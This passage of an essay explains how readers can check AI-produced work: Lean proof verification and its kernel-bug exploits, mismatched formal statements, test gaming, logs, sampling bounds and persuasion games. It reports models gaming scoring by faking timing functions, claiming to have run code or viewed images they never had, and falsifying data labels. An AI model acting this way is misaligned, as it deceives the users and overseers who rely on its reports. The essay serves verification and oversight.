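A reader who traces a citation to its origin finds, at best, a person who examined the evidence, and still has to trust that person. A formal proof, however, contains all the evidence for its theorem, and a computer can check every step. Programs are nearly as easy to check because a reader can run them. An assistant's reports of its own work, such as "I ran the tests", are harder to check because they describe past actions.

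### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which people, and now models, write mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a program to check them. A statement in Lean works like a type in an ordinary programming language, such as "whole number" or "date", and a proof is an object of that type. For example, a proof that every prime above 2 is odd is a function that takes any number, and evidence that it is prime and above 2, and returns evidence that it is odd. Lean works out the function's type and compares it with the statement. If a step doesn't follow, the types don't fit and Lean rejects the proof.

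A small program called the kernel does this checking. People rarely write proof objects by hand and instead use commands called tactics, which build the objects for them. The Lean reference manual explains that the kernel checks whatever a tactic produces, so a bug in a tactic can't make a false theorem pass. An error by a model that writes the proof can't either. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, says it doesn't matter if the model hallucinates nonsense, because the checker will reject the proof and the model will have to try again.

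The reader does have to trust the kernel, which has had bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving a positive whole number when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, eventually gives 1. The disproof was invalid, but Lean accepted it because it exploited a bug in the kernel. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the forum user skybrian quotes the developers as saying they released a fix an hour after receiving the report.

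Before the fix, a malicious file could make Lean accept any theorem. According to Lean's release notes (2026), the bug also got past comparator, Lean's strictest checking tool. An independently written kernel, nanoda, didn't have this bug, but Kumar showed that a single file could exploit both this bug and a different one in nanoda. A second kernel therefore adds less protection against someone looking for bugs in both. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed a bogus proof with Lean's check marks beside it. The proof exploited a fault outside the kernel, in a function that cuts up strings of text.

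An honest mistake is unlikely to trigger such a bug in exactly the right way. The Lean manual therefore recommends different checks for honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, and malicious ones, which are written to fool the checker. It groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones.

### What Lean checked in the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an AI-found refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with a proof in Lean. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* on-off switches can be set to meet every condition on a list, where each condition involves three of the switches. Trying every setting takes 2^*n* attempts. The hypothesis is that, for some number *c* above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(*cn*) (Computational Complexity, *The Exponential Time Refutation*,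 2026).

Leaving out a factor that grows much more slowly, the new algorithms need at most

2^(*K n* log log *n* / √log *n*)

steps, where *K* is a constant. Dividing the exponent by *n* gives *K* log log *n* / √log *n*, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. So whatever *c* is, the exponent eventually falls below *cn*, and the hypothesis is false.

OpenAI's Lean file proves a weaker bound than its paper does, with (log log *n*)² in place of log log *n*. The exponent in the weaker bound, divided by *n*, still shrinks to zero, so the file also refutes the hypothesis. If *K* were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the paper's bound would improve on trying every setting once *n* passed 65,536, but the Lean file's bound would do so only once *n* passed 2^65,536, a number with almost 20,000 digits. A reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the paper could rightly conclude that the hypothesis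 is false, but not that Lean had checked the announced running time.

Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) describes another gap. Both Lean proofs measured time on a theoretical machine, while the papers gave times for a model of an ordinary computer. Carlos Toledo, who was independently replicating the results, pointed out that the step from one to the other was informal. On November 6 he reported machine checks that closed the gap for both companies, although some connecting steps are still in prose.

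Somebody also has to compare the theorem in the Lean file with the theorem in the paper, which Lean can't do. Anthropic's paper says that AI models made this comparison and that other instances of the models that wrote the Lean proof reviewed it. By Goldman's calculation, a second instance that would misread the paper in the same way adds little evidence. According to Novaknown, Totó Busnello read both companies' formal statements by hand but didn't compare them with the papers.

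The refutation no longer depends on these files alone. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs by October 28, and Cook (2026) reported another a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

### When the formal statement is the wrong one

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a two-line Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is 3 or more. The Lean statement is false because it doesn't exclude zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is fairly harmless because a sound kernel will never accept a proof of a false statement.

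A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* states in Lean that every prime above 2 is odd, but adds the assumption that the prime equals 4. No prime equals 4, so the theorem applies to no number, and Lean accepts it under the name "primes_are_odd".

Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately included a subtler mistake in his formal statement of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. His version, in effect, required primes *p* and *q* with *p* + *q* − *N* = 0, where *N* is the even number. This looks equivalent to *p* + *q* = *N*, but subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 + 3 − 20 equals 0. The pair 3 and 3 therefore satisfies the equation for every even number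 from 6 upwards. The proof passed six kernel checks. When Karazoupis tested the pair on 999,998 even numbers, it added up to only one of them.

Mismatches also occur when nobody is trying to mislead. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean code. The Xena post reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, or 13 percent, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader might assume it did because the code was included.

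Sometimes a paper and its Lean proof state the same theorem but argue for it differently. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow doesn't follow the argument in its paper. The theorem in the Lean file is still proved, but readers can't use the Lean check as evidence that a particular step in the paper is right. In an interview with Cole (2026) in *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update*, Leonardo de Moura, who leads Lean's development, calls mistakes in stating problems serious but is less worried about differences in how the proof goes.

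Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in written mathematics. Their result is about all possible texts, and a competent reader can still quickly see that a particular statement should have excluded zero.

A theorem may also depend on axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof once a file declares them. P versus NP is the open question of whether every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly can also be solved quickly. The package *p_ne_np*, listed in Lean's package index Reservoir, offers a "machine-verified proof" that the answer is no, using two axioms. Arthanari (2026), in *Lean 4 Machine-Verified Proof of P = NP*, claims the answer is yes. At least one of them is wrong, so the words "machine-verified" in a title can't settle the question. The first proof establishes its conclusion only if both axioms are true, so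 a reader who doubts the conclusion should check the axioms first.

### Checking a proof that a model wrote

The manual and the Xena post together suggest this procedure:

1. Read the theorem in the file and every definition it uses, and compare them with the claim in the answer.
2. Build the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer where a malicious file can do no damage.
3. Run the command that lists the theorem's axioms. Three are standard (propext, Classical.choice and Quot.sound). If the list includes sorryAx, somebody left out part of the proof. Any other axiom is an assumption to judge separately.
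4. Write the theorem's statement in a separate file, without the model's help, and run comparator in the mode that uses several kernels. It confirms that the model's file proves exactly that statement, with no axioms beyond the permitted ones.

Most of the reader's effort goes into the first step, and the amount depends little on the length of the proof. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, and Buzzard needed a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory to build it, but the statement takes only a few lines. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard knew of nobody who claimed to have checked the most difficult definitions carefully. He thought the best evidence that they were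 correct was that the proof succeeded, since a mistake in a definition could easily have made the theorem false.

Someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true can use a Lean check without understanding the proof, provided the statement is short enough to read. Some mathematicians think this procedure misses the point of proof. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that a theorem becomes accepted only after people have read, criticised and absorbed it, and that hundreds of unreadable proofs use up the attention this requires. They are right that a Lean check explains nothing.

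Benjamin Friedman believes results verified in Lean but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" (*Human skepticism and formal verification*, Proofs and Prompts, 2026). It is an appeal to authority, but the authorities are Lean's developers and the people who have looked for bugs in it, and their track record doesn't depend on the model being checked.

### What a proved property of a program covers

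The same method works for programs. Someone writes down a property, such as "this program never reads memory it shouldn't", and a checker confirms a proof that the property holds for every input the statement covers. This has usually taken a great deal of work. For example, verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years. Kleppmann expects AI to greatly reduce that work, so that people can verify much more software.

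A proof can show that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a given size. Tests could establish this only by trying every such input. But the proof doesn't cover larger inputs, and a program without memory errors can still give the wrong answer.

kirancodes.me shows where bugs can remain. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, and proved it correct in Lean. The blog's author looked for bugs and found two, both outside what the proofs covered. One let an attacker stop the program from working, and nobody had written a property that ruled this out. The other was in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that runs Lean programs, which the proofs took for granted.

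Choosing which property to prove is harder than it looks, even for the programmer's rule about two-digit years. Suppose the assistant proves that the rule never produces a birth year after 2026. A rule that gave every customer the year 1900 would also meet that condition. The programmer could add that the last two digits must match the record. Then 27 has to become 1927, but 05 could become 1905 or 2005. Nothing in the record shows whether that customer is about 121 or about 21, so no proof about the rule can show that it finds the right century.

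### When tests pass and the task is not done

Tests check only the cases that somebody wrote down, and a model can sometimes change what they measure. The Decoder reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's o3 in 2025 and found that it tried to game the scoring in about 1 to 2 percent of cases. In one case, where the score depended on speed, o3 replaced Python's timing functions with code that returned artificially short times, which made its program look fast in the results.

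Gaming the tests in 1 or 2 percent of attempts matters more on hard tasks. Suppose, with invented figures, that an assistant makes 100 attempts at an easy task, and 60 pass honestly while 2 pass by gaming the tests. About 3 percent of the passes are then false. If 100 attempts at a harder task produce 2 honest passes and 2 gamed ones, half of the passes are false. A surprising success therefore deserves closer checking than an expected one.

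The programmer can first check whether the assistant changed any test files, or any other file that affects how the tests run. Running the original tests on the new code then shows whether the pass depended on such a change. It also helps to add a test that the assistant hasn't seen, such as one with the year 27.

### False reports of completed work

A model can also report tests that it never ran. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, published in 2025 by the non-profit laboratory Transluce, describes a version of o3 that had no tool for running code but often claimed to have run some. In one conversation, the model gave a number that it said was prime and described a program it claimed to have used to check it. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, the model blamed a copying error. In another conversation, it claimed to have done a calculation on a MacBook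 Pro outside ChatGPT.

Models can also falsely report having looked at something. *Introducing GPT-5* (OpenAI, 2025) describes asking models questions about charts after removing all the images. o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for GPT-5. OpenAI also estimated that, in ordinary ChatGPT use, 4.8 percent of o3's answers and 2.1 percent of GPT-5's were deceptive, which included claiming to have done work that the model hadn't done.

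The first test produced much higher figures because it was designed to elicit false reports by leaving out the image, which few users forget to attach. The lower figures are closer to what a typical user would have encountered in 2025, and the higher ones to what happened when a step failed without warning, for example because a file didn't load. Neither set measures the rate for a model released in late 2026.

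Models also give false reports when asked for work beyond their abilities. Halstead and Westover asked o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to give the result of a piece of code by carrying out the algorithm exactly as written. They say that models given such requests sometimes claim to have done the work, and that the written reasoning often shows the deception to be intentional. Readers can check the result by running the code, without settling whether the deception was intentional, although a correct result wouldn't show that the model had followed every step.

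Training may encourage such reports if it rewards an unchecked "done".

### Checking a report against the log

When an assistant runs a program, the model writes a request, and the surrounding software carries it out and can record the command and its output. That record is good evidence because the model didn't write it. A model can also write lines that look exactly like a log, such as "212 passed in 3.4s", straight into its answer, but these are no better as evidence than the sentence "I ran the tests".

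To check "I ran the new rule on all 1,205 rows", the programmer can do the following:

1. Run the rule again on a clean copy of the data. If the results are satisfactory, it may not matter whether the assistant ran it before.
2. Find the log that the surrounding software kept. A log file in the project folder is weaker evidence, because an assistant that can edit the code can usually edit that file too.
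3. Read the command as well as the output. A command that merely prints "1,205 rows processed" leaves a genuine log entry with those words in it.
4. Compare the files before and after the assistant's work, using the project's version history. This also checks statements such as "I changed nothing else".

Rerunning is usually the best of these checks when it is quick, because it tests the result the programmer cares about. But it can't show what happened earlier. If the assistant says it backed up a table before changing it, rerunning the backup would only copy the changed data. The programmer has to find the original backup and compare its creation time with the time of the first change in the log.

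When an assistant reports "I read the file", a programmer can check the log to see whether the software opened the file and how much of it the model received. Some tools pass on only the first part of a long file, so the assistant may have seen 200 lines out of 2,000. If the log contains no request to open the file, and nobody pasted its contents into the conversation, the report is almost certainly false. If the log shows that the model received the whole file, the report is true in that sense, but the model may still have ignored the contents. The programmer can ask the assistant which line supports its conclusion and then read that line.

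## What a partial check says about the rest

Checking every statement in a long answer can take longer than doing the work without an assistant, so readers usually stop partway. They may confirm the first half of a sentence but not the second, or check only ten sentences out of forty.

### A sentence with one checkable half

Suppose a manager asks the assistant about the last quarter and it answers, "Sales fell 12 percent because customers lost trust." The manager can check the 12 percent fall against the company's accounts in a minute, but no single record can show whether lost trust caused it. This example and the probabilities below are invented.

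Let A be the fall in sales and B the claim that lost trust caused it. The probability that the whole sentence is true is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A).

If the manager gives A (sales fell by 12 percent) a probability of 0.8, and would give B (the stated cause) a probability of 0.3 if A were true, the whole sentence has a probability of 0.24. Confirming the fall raises this only to 0.30, because a competitor's price cut could have caused the same fall. If the accounts had shown a rise, the whole sentence would have been false.

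The second half may still have consequences that the manager can check. If the wrong birthdays in the database made customers lose trust in the company, those it congratulated on turning 121 should have cut their spending more than the others. Comparing the two groups would move the 0.3 up or down, but checking the sales total again can't.

Readers may not judge the two halves of a statement separately. *The Half-Truth Effect and Its Implications for Sustainability* (2022) reports an experiment in which 287 people each read a social media post that joined two statements with "therefore". One post began with the true premise that sustainable practices may be costly for businesses and drew the false conclusion that sustainability means choosing the environment over people. Posts with a true premise and a false conclusion were rated more truthful than posts that opened with a falsehood, and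 their ratings didn't differ significantly from those of posts with two true halves. Participants rated the whole post, so the ratings don't show how far they believed the false conclusion. In a second experiment with 425 people, the half-truth effect initially appeared only among those least inclined to find meaningless sentences profound.

### What 20 clean checks establish

When an answer contains many statements, a reader can check a random sample. If a share *e* of the assistant's statements are wrong, the probability that 20 randomly chosen ones are all correct is (1 − *e*)^20. Setting this to 0.05 gives

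*e* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14.

If more than 14 percent of the statements were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of 20 would be less than 1 in 20. When such a sample has no errors, statisticians call 14 percent the 95 percent upper limit on the error rate. For larger samples with no errors, 3 divided by the number of statements checked is a good approximation of this limit.

| Random statements checked, with no errors found | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
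|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

One error among the 20 would raise the limit to about 22 percent. The limit isn't a best guess. A reader who already knows the assistant's long track record should use that too.

These figures apply to the large supply of statements that the sample came from. For a single answer with 40 statements, the limit on the error rate in the unchecked part is looser. If four of the 40 were wrong, a random half would miss all four about 5 percent of the time. A reader who checks a random 20 and finds no errors therefore can't quite rule out four errors in the other 20, an error rate of 20 percent.

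The sample has to be random. A reader can number the statements and use a random number generator, which is better than asking the assistant which ones to check.

### How a clean sample can mislead

People tend to check what is easy to check. In an invented example, 60 percent of an assistant's statements are easy to check and 2 percent of those are wrong, while 30 percent of the harder ones are wrong. The overall error rate is 13.2 percent. A reader who checks 20 easy statements will find no errors about 67 percent of the time, but a random sample of 20 from all the statements would have no errors only about 6 percent of the time.

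Checking only the first statements in an answer can cause the same problem. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested 16 small models by asking for five facts about a topic in each question. The models got the first fact right 51 percent of the time and the fifth 30 percent. These models are much weaker than current commercial ones, for which the size of the drop may differ.

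Errors can also cluster. In the same test, the models gave a correct fact 57 percent of the time after four correct ones, but only 24 percent of the time after three wrong ones. This may reflect how familiar the topics were rather than one error causing the next, because half the topics came from Wikipedia's most-viewed pages and half from its least-viewed. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) found only a weak link between neighbouring errors in long answers. It attributes most of the decline in accuracy to models exhausting their reliable knowledge and then generating speculative claims.

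Whatever causes errors to cluster, a random sample from the whole list still gives a valid upper limit on the error rate, because the draw doesn't depend on where the errors are. The limit can be too low if the reader checks only a few paragraphs and generalizes to the rest. If the 20 checked statements come from four paragraphs, and each paragraph's five statements are either all right or all wrong, the reader has in effect made four checks. The upper limit is then 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or about 53 percent.

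Even if every statement in a random sample passes the check, the sample by itself gives no evidence about kinds of statement it left out. If the programmer draws 20 citations at random and finds that the sources support all of them, the 14 percent limit applies to the assistant's citations, but not to its forecasts or its explanations of why sales fell. To extend the result to those, the programmer would need evidence that an assistant that is accurate about one kind of statement is also accurate about the other.

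### Whether accuracy carries over to what is hard to check

That evidence is difficult to collect because someone has to determine whether the hard-to-check statements are true before counting the errors. Researchers have mostly used substitutes, such as judgments whose outcomes become known later.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Tasteful Agent*, collected records of AI agents working on software and machine-learning tasks. They cut each record off at a point where the agent could take either of two directions, then asked 14 models which direction had turned out better. A model had to choose correctly with the options in both orders, so guessing would score 25 percent. The average score was 62 percent when a decisive fact was already visible in the record, and 21 percent when only further work could show which direction was better.

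The researchers also compared the models' scores with their results on SWE-bench Verified, where models fix real software bugs and a program tests the fixes. Across 11 models the correlation was 0.63 (0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one), but with so few models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.89. For the software questions, which should have matched SWE-bench most closely, the correlation was only 0.37. The four models with the highest SWE-bench scores were within 4 points of one another on that benchmark, but 10.7 points apart on the questions about direction.

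Training experiments also show that models with similar scores on checkable tasks can differ widely on other tasks. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), several versions of one model scored between 77.6 and 81.0 on a set of mathematics problems. On AlpacaEval, which rates answers to open-ended requests, versions with nearly identical accuracy on checkable tasks ranged from 29.9 to 61.2. AlpacaEval measures which answers a judge prefers, though, so a low score doesn't mean a model's statements were false.

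Some judgments remain difficult even for models that do very well on checkable work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models could choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers on 60 percent of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77 percent for another human expert. A commenter on the forum version objected that the model had used very little reasoning text and had no web search, so it might do better with more resources.

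*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming, concludes that how well these systems do depends most on whether someone can check the result, not on how difficult the task is. Where no test exists, failures are silent, as when a model writes plausible but inaccurate documentation. Benchmarks therefore overstate how well the systems do on work that has no tests.

These results suggest that success on checkable tasks is weak evidence of success elsewhere. Most of them compare models with one another, so they don't show how often one assistant's hard statements are true when its easy ones are.

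Asking about a fact separately can also mislead. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found that the models they tested were usually more accurate when they got each question alone than when they answered all five together. The models were either right in both formats or wrong in both in 73 to 78 percent of cases. At the accuracy most of the models had, 50 to 58 percent would have matched by chance.

### A listener who can check one thing

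Checking a random sample of claims works well when errors are accidental. Economists have also studied speakers who know which of their claims are weak and choose their words accordingly.

Suppose a contractor offers the programmer a new date module. Its accuracy and speed are each scored from 0 to 1, with every score equally likely. The programmer should accept the module if the two scores add up to at least 1, but has time to test only one of them. The contractor knows both scores and wants the module accepted whatever they are. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) works out the best rule for a listener in the programmer's position.

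If the programmer ignores the contractor, tests the module's accuracy and accepts any score of at least 0.5, a quarter of the decisions will be wrong. The programmer could instead ask the contractor for both values, test one at random and accept the module if the result matches the stated value. This does no better, because a contractor with a bad module can state one value truthfully, exaggerate the other and get the module accepted half the time.

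It works better to let the contractor choose which quality to test, and to accept the module if that quality reaches a threshold *z*. The programmer will then accept some bad modules that are strong on one quality and very weak on the other, which happens with probability (1 − *z*)². The programmer will also reject some good modules with both values just below *z*, with probability (2*z* − 1)²/2. The total,

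(1 − *z*)² + (2*z* − 1)²/2,

is smallest at *z* = 2/3, where it equals 1/9 + 1/18, or 1/6.

No rule can do better here, because some mistakes are unavoidable. Suppose a good module has values of (0.6, 0.6) for accuracy and speed, and two bad ones have (0.6, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.6). The contractors with the bad modules can say anything the contractor with the good one says. If the programmer accepts the good module after testing its accuracy, the (0.6, 0.3) module also gets through, and if the programmer tests speed instead, the (0.3, 0.6) module does. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that the probabilities of a mistake on three such modules always add up to at least 1.

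For some other claims, random testing is the best rule. In one of the paper's examples, a lawyer claims that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge has time to investigate only one. If each testimony can take ten equally likely values, checking one witness at random leads to the wrong decision in 5 percent of cases, while any rule without randomness is wrong in at least 9 percent. But if the lawyer claimed that the two testimonies were identical, random testing wouldn't help. The judge could do no better than to reject the claim without checking, which would be wrong in 10 percent of cases.

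### When one random test reveals everything

*Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification* (Carroll and Egorov, 2019) considers a speaker with a different goal. Suppose the contractor's pay is proportional to the total quality, *x* + *y*, that the programmer believes the module has. The programmer asks the contractor to name a probability *p*, then tests accuracy with probability *p* and speed otherwise. An honest contractor names *p* = *x*/(*x* + *y*), so the programmer can work out the untested value from the tested one.

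With accuracy 0.6 and speed 0.3, the honest answer is 2/3. If the accuracy test shows 0.6, the programmer infers that speed must be half of that. A contractor who claims that the two qualities are equal names 1/2 instead. The accuracy test then makes the total look like 1.2, but the speed test makes it look like 0.6, and the average is still 0.9. In general, a contractor who names any other probability *q* between 0 and 1 creates an average impression of

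*q* × (*x*/*q*) + (1 − *q*) × (*y*/(1 − *q*)) = *x* + *y*,

so lying gains nothing on average. It makes the outcome a gamble, which a contractor who dislikes risk would rather avoid.

Whether the programmer can learn everything depends on how the contractor's payoff V combines the two qualities. If V is submodular, extra speed adds no more to the payoff when accuracy is high than when it is low. Carroll and Egorov prove that full learning is always possible in this case. If V is strictly supermodular, extra speed adds more when accuracy is high, and full learning is impossible. With two qualities and V(0, 0) = 0, the exact condition for full learning is that

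V(*x*, *y*) ≤ V(*x*, 0) + V(0, *y*)

for all values of *x* and *y*. Suppose the payoff is the lower of the two values. Then V(1, 1) is 1, while V(1, 0) and V(0, 1) are both 0. To stop a contractor with (0, 1) from claiming (1, 1), the programmer would have to test accuracy every time. Stopping one with (1, 0) would require testing speed every time, and the programmer can't do both.

The contractor who only wants acceptance also breaks this condition, because scoring 0.6 on both qualities is good enough, while scoring 0.6 on one and 0 on the other is not. So does a speaker who profits from "Sales fell 12 percent because customers lost trust" only if the reader believes both halves. A list of independent facts, where the speaker gets credit for each one separately, is closer to the sum *x* + *y*, for which one random test is enough.

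### When the speaker chooses what gets checked

*Checking Cheap Talk* (Ball and Gao, 2025) describes a seller who tells a buyer which qualities of a product are best, without saying how good they are. The buyer checks one of those and buys only if it is good. Suppose there are two qualities, each good with probability 1/2 independently of the other. A buyer who checks one at random buys half the time. If the seller points to the better one and the buyer checks it, the buyer buys three quarters of the time, because the check fails only when both are bad.

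A buyer can gain more by checking what the seller points to than by checking at random. Suppose the product is worth 1 for each good quality and costs 0.9. The buyer gains 0.325 on average by following the seller's advice, and 0.30 by checking at random. At prices above 1, checking at random is better.

Letting the seller choose which quality is checked also changes what the buyer should infer about the other one. If the buyer checks one at random and finds it good, the other is still good with probability 1/2. But if the seller points to the better one and it is good, three cases are equally likely: only the first quality is good, only the second is, or both are. The unchecked quality is good in just one of these cases, so the probability falls to 1/3. A successful check on something the speaker singled out can therefore lower the trust that the rest deserves.

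### What people did in the laboratory

Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, had about 550 people play games of this kind for money. A sender saw two cards, each numbered from 1 to 9, and told a receiver their values, truthfully or not. In one version, the hand was good if the cards added up to at least 11. The receiver earned a point for accepting a good hand or rejecting a bad one, and the sender earned one whenever the receiver accepted.

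Receivers who couldn't check anything decided correctly 52 percent of the time, slightly less than the 56 percent they would have got by always rejecting. Seeing one card raised this to 78 percent when the receiver chose the card and 77 percent when the sender did. The theoretical best was 81 percent.

Checking didn't make senders significantly more honest about bad hands, but it did change how they lied. They reported 12 percent of bad hands truthfully without checks, and 19 percent when the receiver could check a card. When a bad hand included a card of 7 or more, 61 percent of senders facing a receiver's check stated the higher card truthfully and inflated the lower one. When senders chose which card to show, 79 percent did this.

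A matching card seems to have reassured receivers about the other one. In an earlier version of the paper, Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020) report that receivers who chose a card and found that it matched were very likely to accept the hand, even if the card was low. The value claimed for the unchecked card also influenced them, a little over half as much as the value of the card they had seen. Relying on the unchecked claim hurt them less than it might have, because their checks had already exposed many of the liars.

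Studies of AI answers support the same conclusion, but less directly. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), another account of the experiment by Ding and colleagues, suggests that readers may treat one well-chosen citation as enough to confirm an answer. *When Should I Trust This?* describes a study by Kim and colleagues in which verifying sources made people better at judging when to rely on an answer, although some still relied on answers too much. Neither study separates belief in the cited statements from belief in the uncited ones beside them.

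### Whether a model fits these games

The speakers in these games know the truth about every quality, want a particular result and choose their message with the check in mind. The laboratory senders fit that description fairly well, but a model may lack information about which of its statements are weak, and it incurs no penalty in the conversation if a reader finds an error. Carroll and Egorov's listener also has to know how the speaker's payoff depends on what the listener believes, but few readers know what a company rewarded in training.

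Models sometimes falsify results. The forum post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* reports that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, caught OpenAI's Astra falsifying data labels in 0.17 percent of runs of a simulated research task. The laboratory senders misreported more than 80 percent of their bad hands. The tasks are too different for a fair comparison, but Astra's low rate suggests that it would be a mistake to treat every answer as the work of a determined liar.

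So although a random check would make the contractor more honest, it may not do the same for a model. The warning about singled-out statements is still useful, because it depends on how the checked statement was chosen, whatever the motive. If an assistant adds links only where its search found good support, the linked statements will be more reliable than the rest, even if nobody meant to mislead.

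### How to divide trust between the parts

A workable rule is to trust a checked statement as far as the check supports it, and to extend that trust to an unchecked statement only if there is reason to expect both to be right or both to be wrong.

Checking a random sample from one class of statements gives a reason to extend the result to the rest of that class. If 20 randomly chosen citations all check out, the programmer can apply the 14 percent limit on the error rate to the assistant's other citations on similar subjects. To judge the assistant's forecasts, the programmer should use a record of its past forecasts or, if there is none, keep the earlier estimate. If the assistant picked the 20 citations, they are weaker evidence about the rest than a random sample would be, and perhaps no evidence at all.

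Checking one statement also gives evidence about others that rely on the same source or step of work, especially when the check fails. If the log shows that the assistant never opened the accounts, every figure it attributed to them is unsupported, including any that happen to be right. A wrong date that the assistant recalled from memory gives much less reason to doubt a total that it calculated with a program.

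When only half of a sentence has been checked, the reader should estimate the probability of the other half separately and multiply the two probabilities. It also matters which half a decision depends on. The manager can revise the sales budget using the confirmed 12 percent alone. A campaign to win back customers' trust would depend on the unchecked half, which has an estimated probability of 0.3, so before paying for one, the manager should find out whether the customers congratulated on turning 121 spent less.

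## Statements about the model's own states

A good record with citations gives little reason to believe an assistant about itself, so own-state statements need evidence of their own. How much evidence anyone can collect depends on the statement. Suppose the coding assistant ends an answer like this (invented):

> I'm 80 percent sure this fixes the problem. I chose 29 as the cut-off because Marsh and Oduya recommend it. I would choose it again if given the same task. I was reluctant to edit a second file.

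| Statement | Kind | What somebody could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm 80 percent sure" | Stated confidence | How often its 80 percent statements turn out true |
| "Because Marsh and Oduya recommend it" | Account of a reason | The cut-off it chooses without their paper |
| "I would choose it again" | Prediction of its own behaviour | What it does when it gets the task again |
| "I was reluctant" | Report of experience | Nothing that researchers agree on |

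### Stated confidence

If the assistant says it is 80 percent sure of a fix and the fix fails, the figure may still have been a good one, since one in five such statements should fail. A single outcome can refute only a stated confidence of 0 or 100 percent. But a reader can collect 100 answers given at 80 percent and count how many were right. Calibration is the agreement between the stated confidence and the share of answers that were right. If the assistant is well calibrated and its errors are independent, the count will fall between 72 and 88 at least 95 percent of the time, so 60 right answers would show overconfidence. With only 20 answers, the range is 13 to 19, and the count for an assistant that was really right 70 or 90 percent of the time would usually fall in that range too.

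An assistant that is right 80 percent of the time and attaches "80 percent" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence figures don't help the reader choose which answers to check. To be useful for that, the figures have to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Researchers measure this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher figure than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

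*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a model's statements had one of the two properties but not the other. In August 2026, the researchers had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling. The model stated a probability for each and then spent about three weeks trying to settle them. The researchers excluded 13 because someone had already settled them or because the question was badly posed. For the other 87, the average stated probability was 62 percent, and the model settled nine, or 10 percent.

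| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Share settled |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 38% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0% |

The model's estimates were far too high but still useful for ranking, with an AUROC of 0.71. The 17 conjectures rated at 75 percent or more included four of the nine successes, a success rate of 24 percent, compared with 7 percent for the rest. A mathematician with time for only a few attempts should have started with those 17, without expecting three in four to work. The list left out everything the model rated below 50 percent, so the test can't show whether the model was too pessimistic about those problems.

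Models do better on ordinary questions. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 four-choice questions, ranging from calculations to the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book. They scored each answer by

(*p* − *y*)²,

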